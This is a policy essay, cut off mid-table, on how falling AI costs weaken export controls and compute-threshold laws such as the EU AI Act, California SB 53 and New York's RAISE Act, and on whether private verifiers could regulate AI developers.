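To double the delay, a control must square the factor by which it raises costs. A five-year delay would require a 243-fold increase if costs fall by a factor of 3 each year (r = 3), and a roughly 370,000-fold increase if they fall by a factor of 13 (r = 13). It is hard to imagine an export control that achieves the larger increase. A ten-month delay is still useful, because it is longer than most of the measured lags between closed and open-weight models.

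Real controls would probably cause less delay. One reason is that a control can speed up the fall in costs. American chip rules are partly why Chinese developers design such efficient models. Suppose an actor needs costs to fall a hundredfold, and a control that raises its costs ninefold leads developers to economise so well that r, the factor by which costs fall each year, rises from 3 to 4. The control then delays the actor by less than nine months instead of two years.

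Loopholes also weaken controls. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* discusses a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because American export law did not restrict the subsidiaries' access to AI. For a company that already had an office in Singapore, k was close to 1, so the controls caused almost no delay.

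The formula also assumes that costs fall smoothly, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, the cost of training that model immediately drops to zero for everyone else. Chip controls can still make the model more expensive to run, but they no longer cause the part of the delay that came from training.

The same kind of arithmetic applies to enforcement. Suppose that ten actors want a capability when it first appears, that every tenfold fall in cost multiplies their number by ten, and that an agency can watch 1,000 of them. The agency reaches its limit after a hundredfold fall in cost, which takes 4.2 years at r = 3 and 1.8 years at r = 13. Doubling its staff delays this by eight months or three months. The agency would gain far more time from a method whose effort grows only with the square root of the number of actors, so that watching 100 times as many people takes ten times the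 effort. A budget that covered 1,000 actors under the old method could then cover a million, and the agency would reach its limit after 10.5 years or 4.5 years. Checking the few suppliers from whom everyone has to buy might come close to this, but investigating suspects one at a time would not.

Users can also respond to a control by getting AI elsewhere. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models the choice between channels that society can and cannot monitor. A policy that changes their relative costs may steer people towards the monitored channel, as intended, but it may also achieve little or speed up proliferation. Strict identity checks on a closed model, for instance, might send a harmless but impatient company to an open-weight model on its own servers. Open-weight models are already cheaper for some uses, as AISI found in its simulated network attack.

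Distillation raises a similar difficulty. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical countermeasures, such as making distillation more expensive or degrading the resulting models, are unlikely by themselves to remove the incentive to distil. That seems right as long as copying much of a frontier model's ability remains far cheaper than developing it from scratch.

### When a lead protects others

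Falling costs also help the leaders, so the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe can keep the largest investors ahead even as the access effect spreads older capabilities. A leading company could use its position to protect everyone else, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before others can find them with weaker models.

Whether this works depends partly on the size of the lead. The lead is largest over individuals and much smaller over authoritarian states or irresponsible companies, which can afford to train models close to the frontier. It also shrinks when the leaders approach a performance ceiling, beyond which extra computation adds little of practical use. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even an enormous budget could buy only a slight improvement. The access effect continues after the leaders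 reach a ceiling, and the followers eventually catch up.

A brief from MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, predicts that in AI more broadly, "meek" models built with modest resources will approach the performance of the best ones over time, because each additional dollar of computation yields less improvement. There was little sign of this in hacking in July 2026, when Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at building exploits.

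Convergence would not necessarily be bad for defenders, though. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. A defender's model finds 80% of them and the defender repairs those, which leaves 200. An attacker's weaker model finds 60% of the remaining flaws, or 120. If both models improve until the defender's finds 98% and the attacker's finds 96%, the defender's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to two, but the attacker finds only 19 flaws. In this example, the defender benefits more from having a very good model than from having a large lead over the attacker. Nineteen flaws may still be plenty for an attacker, who needs only one. The calculation also assumes that the defender goes first and installs every repair.

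The kind of technical progress also affects who gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help developers with a lot of computing power most from those that improve efficiency at every scale. Restrictions on chips can preserve a lead that rests on the first kind, but are much less effective at preserving one that rests on the second, because developers with few chips benefit from those innovations too.

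Some dangerous capabilities may not need much computing power. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Training it took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3 in the same year. Similar biological tools could contribute to weapons development, and a small laboratory might build one before any large developer had studied the danger.

Even a large lead is useless to defenders who can't pay for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* made this point about organisations that neglect security, and *Tipping the Scales* (2025) extends it to those that take security seriously. The most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot of computation for each use. A defender may be unable to afford that for every system it guards, while an attacker can concentrate on one. In AISI's simulation, a run of Anthropic's Opus cost $85. At that price, a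 defender with 10,000 networks would pay $850,000 to test each of them once, while an attacker could try one of them for $85.

Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful, because leading developers own more chips than a rogue actor and can run many more copies of a model. Both arguments can be true, since a developer's chips don't protect a hospital's vulnerable network unless someone pays the developer to defend it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may need to pay. Governments may also need to change the law so that defensive AI can enter sensitive networks, or even read private messages to catch manipulation, which carries obvious risks.

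### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a nonproliferation strategy to keep terrorists and other malicious actors from getting AI they could use to cause a catastrophe. As Toner summarises it, the strategy relies on compute security (tracking advanced chips and restricting their spread), information security (keeping model weights from leaking or being stolen) and AI safeguards (technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker). Their proposal treats the rivalry between great powers separately.

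Toner agrees with much of the reasoning behind the proposal. She accepts that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She also accepts that anyone who wants to indefinitely keep such models from spreading has few options beyond these three, but she objects to the word "indefinitely".

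Her argument depends on what a policy targets. A *frontier target* is whichever models are the most advanced at the time. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, whichever model reaches it. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so a policy with a frontier target only has to cover a few large developers. But the risk of misuse comes from models reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability, which keeps getting cheaper to do.

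Toner compares this with a world where the uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed that way, which is one reason nuclear nonproliferation is a misleading precedent.

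Chip tracking could be quite good at finding the next frontier model but nearly useless against a copy of an old one. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, which favours an international pause, concedes that nobody may be able to detect a small training run on a single computer. Going well beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that many chips are hard to hide.

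Regulators can try to keep up by lowering the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a dangerous capability every nine months, as they did for image recognition, the threshold has to fall 16-fold in three years to keep covering that capability. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that the search for hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop. Better hardware makes this search harder by fitting the same computation into smaller buildings, and new training methods can spread it over distant machines with slow connections.

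An international agreement would also become harder to reach as costs fall. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the United States and China could plausibly build a restraint regime now, each bringing in its allies, because the two countries dominate AI development. If development spreads to more places, more governments will have to agree.

Information security holds up better in one respect, because a laboratory can protect its own weights without tracking anyone outside it, however many people want to steal them. But this doesn't stop other developers from reaching the same capability on their own. Weights also leak, as when Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

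Safeguards work fully only if every developer uses them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that some developers will leave safeguards out because safeguards can make a product worse, and that some countries will permit this. Small teams can also cheaply remove many safeguards once they have a model's weights. The number of developers matters much as it does in the unilateralist's curse, because one permissive developer is enough to make a model without safeguards available. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, which had been at the frontier four years earlier.

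Toner is therefore open to all three pillars as part of a wider strategy. She writes that chip export controls can't prevent somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement, but could reduce the number of players able to build the largest computing clusters. Her case against permanent nonproliferation is convincing for any capability that depends on software alone, but weaker where an attack also needs something physical that stays hard to get.

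### What to do with the buffer

Even if a dangerous capability is going to spread, defenders can prepare for it. The time they have to do so, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer, can be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models, because it starts with a clear forecast, before any model has the capability. If researchers forecast the capability a year before the first closed model has it, and open-weight models follow six months later, defenders have 18 months.

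Limited nonproliferation, such as keeping new frontier models closed for a while, lengthens a buffer by delaying its end, and better forecasting does so by starting it earlier. Toner praises developers for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with tasks such as making a bioweapon. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

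She suggests using the time to teach infrastructure companies about the attacks they will face, build new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. Most are large projects, and several would be hard to finish in 18 months.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose between such measures. They trace the path from the development of an AI capability to its diffusion, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Most proposals for governing advanced AI act on the first two stages. *Adaptation* means reducing the damage from a given capability that has spread to a given extent, and it acts on the later ones:

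- *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or more costly, for example through better detection and prosecution of attackers.
- *Defence* makes it less likely that an attempt succeeds, for example by repairing the software that runs a power grid.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after a success, for example with backup power in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

The effects of adaptation measures multiply. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves their chance of success and remedy halves the damage from each success, expected damage falls to an eighth. A tenfold rise in the number of attackers would more than cancel that reduction, so adaptation does not solve the problem of many actors if each measure has a fixed effect.

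The main advantage of adaptation is that the cost of many adaptive measures depends on how much there is to protect, not on the number of attackers. Once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, nobody can use that flaw, however many people try. A backup generator keeps a hospital ward running regardless of who cut the power. Punishment, however, requires a new investigation for each attacker, so of the three kinds of adaptation, avoidance through punishment will weaken most as capable actors multiply.

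Adaptation also does not restrict beneficial uses. A filter that blocks virology questions may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and doctors. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a better prepared society could allow more open development, which benefits innovation and outside scrutiny, at the same level of risk.

Society may adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures whether it worked. They give smoking as an example of how slow this can be, since effective measures came decades after people widely understood the harm. Organisations may respond slowly because they don't know about the danger, lack the staff or money, or need other countries to act with them. Delay is especially dangerous if the harm is irreversible, because society can't then learn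 from its first failure.

Others have used the idea of a short preparatory window for different purposes. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) urges Washington to turn AI breakthroughs into security capabilities before they reach rivals. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a competitive advantage, because a country that copes better with AI accidents keeps more of the technology's benefits, and even a modest edge could compound. Governments that see resilience this way may fund adaptation that they would not have funded to prevent terrorism. But a government that wants an advantage over its rivals has less reason to share its defences abroad.

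### When progress is very fast

Toner concedes that adaptation might fail. If several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a risk of losing control of AI systems, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could leave too little time to adapt if infrastructure companies are very slow to change their security practices.

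A new technique might also make models that are already in wide use much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Something close to this has since happened with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai says it made by further training an existing base model. Anyone with the older weights and enough computing power could in principle attempt the same.

The strongest case for delaying diffusion is that a control can permanently prevent some harm even if it later lapses. Suppose defenders need 24 months to protect the most important targets, and the capability will be widely available in six. Society is then exposed for 18 months. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% in each exposed month, the total risk is about 17%. A control that delays wide availability by another ten months, as a ninefold increase in cost would at r = 13, cuts the exposure to eight months and the risk to about 8%.

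Delay also preserves the developer's choice, since a developer can end a delay at any time but can't reverse a release. When several threats arrive together, the same few specialists may have to deal with all of them. Holding back one capability for a few months lets them first deal with the threats from another.

Society may also be unable to adapt to some dangers. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to limit the spread of a capability if it strongly favours attackers, if the available defences are too invasive, or if nobody can control the models at all. Because it is hard to predict which capabilities will require this, they think governments should prepare the means in advance, including the power to halt particular lines of research.

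Delay helps only if defenders use the time. If they don't, it only postpones the same danger by ten months. Delay also harms people who would use the models well, including defenders without access to closed models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any intervention to slow the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally to speed it up. They also want investment in resilience and a longer American lead over China to buy time. These aims can conflict. Wider use of AI by hospitals and software companies strengthens defence, but if it comes through open-weight models, attackers get the same models.

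Very fast progress doesn't clearly favour either side of the dispute. It shortens the buffer, which makes adaptation harder, but it also raises r, the rate at which costs fall, so a given control delays access for less time. Someone who expects progress to be that fast has more reason to slow frontier development than to rely on making existing capabilities more expensive.

The two sides may also be closer than they sound. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start, which is close to her own position. The formula also gives a delay of roughly a year or two for a large but imaginable increase in cost. For hacking, that is a good reason to treat every access control as temporary and to start defensive work on the day the control begins. For a capability with no plausible defence, a year or two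 is not enough, and governments would need to decide, before any developer has weights to publish, whether to permit its development.

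## Laws written for a few large developers

The main laws on frontier AI are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They require certain developers to study the dangers of their models, plan how to manage those dangers and report serious incidents. In all three, the main test of which developers have these duties is a compute threshold. None of the laws requires developers to get permission to train or release a model.

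The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the EU and 10^26 in the two states. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives about 15 trillion tokens as typical of leading models at the time. With that much data, a model that used 40 billion parameters per token would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under both thresholds. It would need about 1.1 trillion parameters per token to reach 10^26.

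### Whom the laws cover

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". As Caputo explains, a model enters this category if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The provider must assess the systemic risks, act to reduce them, and report serious incidents and what it did about them. A code of practice sets out the details.

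California's law sets duties for two tiers of developer, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

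New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after reaching a deal with the legislature to amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the main differences are that New York gives developers much less time to report an incident and lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules. Large developers must register with that office and pay its running costs.

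| | EU AI Act (as adopted in 2024) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 FLOP, or a finding of high impact capabilities | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | None | Over $500 million | $500 million or more |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
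| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The laws differ most in their fines. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California. California's fines also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

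Some definitions in the state laws leave out the dangers that grow fastest as the number of capable actors rises. In both states, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A gang that supervises every step of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

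The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a frontier model and sold it to a hundred gangs, the number of capable actors would rise sharply, but the developer might not have to report anything until someone got hurt.

### The federal proposal

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would apply similar rules nationally. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* keeps the 10^26 threshold but exempts any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The fuller duties again apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The draft closes the gap on stolen weights by counting any unauthorised access as an incident. It also counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so a developer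 that failed to publish its framework for a year could owe up to $365 million.

The draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors split it up. They put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September no part of the package had reached the House floor.

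The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows how the July bill differs from the draft. The bill counts help with developing a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk, whether or not a human supervises the attack. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP has basic duties, and those that spend the most on AI must also pay for outside audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its release, for up to 90 days at a time if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would not stop people from using a model whose weights were already public.

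The bill's future is uncertain because Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. It will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before the new one meets on 3 January 2027.

Much of the dispute concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. Trade groups answer that companies need one set of rules for all 50 states. Trahan's latest outline would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband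 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The state laws stand for now, and Illinois has added one. A December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override these laws has been a statute.

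### Why lawmakers count computation

Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but it has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which officials can track. Caputo adds that "scaling laws", the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it, let officials predict roughly how capable the next model will be.

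A high threshold also spares small developers. A university laboratory that trains a modest model can tell at once that it has no duties, without hiring a lawyer or testing the model for weapons knowledge. California's legislature says in the Act that it wants to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A small office can read every report when it supervises only a few companies, and its workload doesn't grow when thousands of people download an open-weight model.

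These advantages last only while the most dangerous models are also the ones that took the most computation, which becomes less true as costs fall.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold that Pilz and colleagues' figures imply for image recognition. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). The table follows an ability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

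| Years later | Computation needed | Above the state threshold? | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

The first developer to build such a model has to assess and report its dangers. A year later, another developer can build an equally dangerous one without any duties under California law. The EU's lower threshold delays this by about two years.

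The same arithmetic supports one objection to the preemption clause. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Over three years, the computation needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold, and the clause would prevent states that noticed the gap from lowering their own thresholds.

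Growing budgets push more models above the threshold, even as old abilities become possible with less compute than the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above the lower threshold by June 2025, so even the low end of the forecast would more than triple Europe's list. Many of those models will be far behind the frontier by then, and some may be less dangerous than a cheaper model that the law doesn't cover.

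A regulator can't correct both errors by moving the threshold. Raising it shortens the list but lets dangerous abilities fall outside the law sooner, and lowering it does the reverse. American lawmakers seem more worried about the long list. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by rule, and its summary mentions no power to lower them. By 1 January 2027 and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, with the aim that "frontier model" describes models at the frontier. If the legislature follows that aim as models grow, it will raise the threshold.

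### Abilities that training computation misses

"Reasoning" models improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, and Caputo points out that a law that counts only training computation misses that work. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and Caputo thinks a court would have to stretch those words a long way to include reasoning. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when leading developers were reportedly disappointed by their largest pretraining runs, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Progress in pretraining has since picked up again, but this doesn't affect the legal point.

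*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at Google DeepMind, calls improvements that come from outside the underlying model "non-model gains" and describes three main kinds.

*Inference gain* comes from spending more computation on each answer. A 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined several of its own attempts. Training a model of that size, even on 30 trillion tokens, takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Lyptus Research found a similar effect in hacking when it tested larger token budgets.

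*Systems gain* comes from what someone builds around a model, such as tools or a program that coordinates several copies of it. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such system to find a previously unknown software flaw. These additions are cheap compared with training, and anyone can copy a design once it is public. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complicated system around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out attacks.

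*Asset gain* comes from something the developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation would have. The improvement is presumably limited to tasks the data covers, but an attacker may need only one task. Few people hold such assets, so asset gain adds fewer capable actors than the other two gains.

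Goemans and colleagues largely accept the objection that the underlying model still limits what any of these methods can do, and that most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that the methods let people do more with widely available models, even if the best results still come from frontier models. For misuse this seems right, since an attacker rarely needs the best model.

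Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold, because the computation used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the total for the model that learns from it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March amendments replaced that definition with California's, which has no such clause. The old clause would have been hard to enforce, because officials would have had to prove where a developer's training data came from, and the developer might be in another country. But it addressed distillation more directly than any other part of the three laws, and lawmakers removed it a few months before the American accusations against Chinese developers.

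California's law adds up the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't lower its total by splitting one large project into several small ones. The total for GLM-5.3, for example, would include the training of its base model. But the law seems not to cover someone who downloads another company's model and removes its safeguards, because it defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

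### Other ways to draw the line

A threshold could move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expected that rule to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a small office could handle. But developers further behind would escape the law, and sooner than under a fixed threshold. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold each year while the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold. The ratio between them grows twelvefold a year, so after about 11 months a model with an ability that began at the frontier could be trained below the threshold. If the threshold were fixed at a tenth of the original largest run, that would take 2.1 years. Developers would also have to know how large their rivals' training runs were to tell whether the law applied to their own models.

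Capability tests measure the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. A law could apply to any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, whatever it cost to train, and this threshold would not become outdated in the way a compute threshold does. The AI Act already allows for this through its "high impact capabilities" route. Caputo doubts this route will matter much in practice, because it isn't clear which of the many general-purpose models need evaluating, and the EU's AI Office has limited staff. He expects officials to rely on the compute threshold and a general sense of which companies matter.

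A law that relies on capability tests would miss models that nobody tests and models that become dangerous after passing. A test measures what the testers can get a model to do, and an attacker with better tools or a larger budget may get it to do more. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could achieve in a given time, which is more useful than looking for an absolute limit. Developers also dislike paying to develop a model before they know whether it will bring them legal duties.

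There is sometimes enough time to test a model before its weights are released. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in the 11 days before its weights were due. That was possible for one prominent model whose developer had announced the date, but it probably wouldn't be for every modified copy that appears online. A workable compromise might be to test models above a low compute threshold, then use the results to decide which ones the duties should apply to.

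*Entity-based regulation* applies to the company instead of the model. Goemans and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2025 paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, describe rules on a company's internal policies, reporting channels and safety staff. They give registration or a licence as stricter options. Such rules cover longer reasoning, new tools and internal use without defining each separately, because the company is responsible for everything it does with AI. California's framework duty and New York's register already partly follow this approach.

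Laws written for a few large developers miss small and scattered actors. A rule about a company's safety committee, for example, doesn't affect a person who runs downloaded weights on rented chips. Goemans and colleagues say that entity-based rules work poorly for open-weight models and for development shared among many groups. They also warn that licences may protect established companies from competition and that compliance may turn into paperwork.

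The choice of financial test also affects which developers a law covers. The draft Great American AI Act would not cover a new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales, however powerful its model. The FRONTIER Act would give that laboratory basic duties, but the fuller duties require more than $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion of AI spending over three years, so they would not apply while it had no sales. Later developers can also stay under a spending test because they pay less for the same work. If costs fall threefold a year, work that cost the first developer $1 billion costs $37 million three years later. The FRONTIER Act also applies its financial tests only to developers that have passed 10^26 FLOP, so it keeps the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

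### First arrivals and early warning

California's legislature knew its law would not cover every developer. AGORA's text of the law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law's stated purpose is to alert policymakers and the public to dangers in the most advanced models. If dangerous abilities usually appear first at a few large companies, a law that requires those companies to describe what they find can start an adaptation buffer even if it never applies to the developers who follow.

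This defence of the laws is sound but limited. Because the duties apply to whichever model crosses the threshold next, legislators don't need to pass a new law each time a model gains a new ability. Officials can also get a warning before the public release. Suppose a developer uses a dangerous model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after that. If the state receives the summary of internal risks three months after internal use began, officials have six months before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

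The warning's usefulness depends on who receives it. The summaries of internal risks are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Incident reports are also exempt. California's officials may pass them to other parts of government, but the law sets no deadline for doing so. The public gets anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. With a lag of four to seven months, an ability could appear in a closed model and spread to an open-weight one between two annual reports. A hospital or software company would have to rely on the reports that developers publish with each model, and developers may remove details from those reports for security reasons.

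Leading developers were already publishing much of this. OpenAI's warning about biological threats, for example, came before any of these laws applied. The laws add consistency, and they penalize developers that mislead the public or stop publishing when competition gets harder. These changes are useful, but governments would have received some of the same warnings without the laws.

The weakest part of the defence is the plan to legislate for everyone else later. SB 53 went from introduction to enforcement in just under a year, and RAISE will take about 19 months from its first passage to its start date. If a legislature waits for a frontier developer to report a dangerous ability before writing rules for followers, open-weight models will probably have that ability before the rules take effect. The legislature could instead write the rules in advance and have them take effect when a large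 developer reports that a model has crossed a stated level of capability, but none of the three laws does this.

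## Accredited private verifiers

A legislature could decide what AI developers must achieve and leave private firms, called verifiers, to check whether they achieve it. This could spare the legislature from rewriting its law for every new danger. The government would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Supporters expect verifiers to hire experts more easily than a government agency can, and to change their tests without waiting for new rules. The supply of verifiers could also grow with the number of developers, because developers would pay for them.

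### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Companies and public bodies that build or use AI would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The main difference from self-regulation is that the government would set the required outcome. Hadfield and Clark argue that a market would attract money and talent to AI regulation, and they want it to operate both within and across countries.

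*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the argument, concedes that the approach will not always work but urges governments to make room for it quickly. It also notes that Eric Schmidt, who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, came to favour a market of AI testing companies.

The approach works best if someone can measure the outcome. Officials can count a driverless car company's crashes per million miles and use that rate to judge whether its regulator is any good. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so a regulator whose clients haven't caused one may be either skilled or lucky.

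### California's SB 813

California has enacted a weak version of the idea. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, and by March the bill proposed that the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. According to McNerney's office, developers could ignore the standards, but those who met them would gain legal protection.

That protection shrank as the bill advanced. The March version gave civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators later dropped the presumption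 too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification but little reason to choose a strict certifier, because the certificate would have protected them equally well whoever issued it. Injured people would have borne the losses from a certifier's mistakes.

The Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to 6, and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's *SB 813*. The final law covers audits of the internal controls a developer needs to comply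 with state law, so the state no longer sets the kind of outcome Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

Other states are at an earlier stage. A bill in the New York State Senate would accredit verifiers with expertise in both corporate compliance and model safety. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due in November 2026, of whether the state should license verifiers.

### The federal bill

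The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, goes much further. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them continuously, including the models they use only internally. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the June draft would have had CAISI run the system and given the agency $100 million a year. The July bill gives the job to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

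| | SB 813 (as enacted) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
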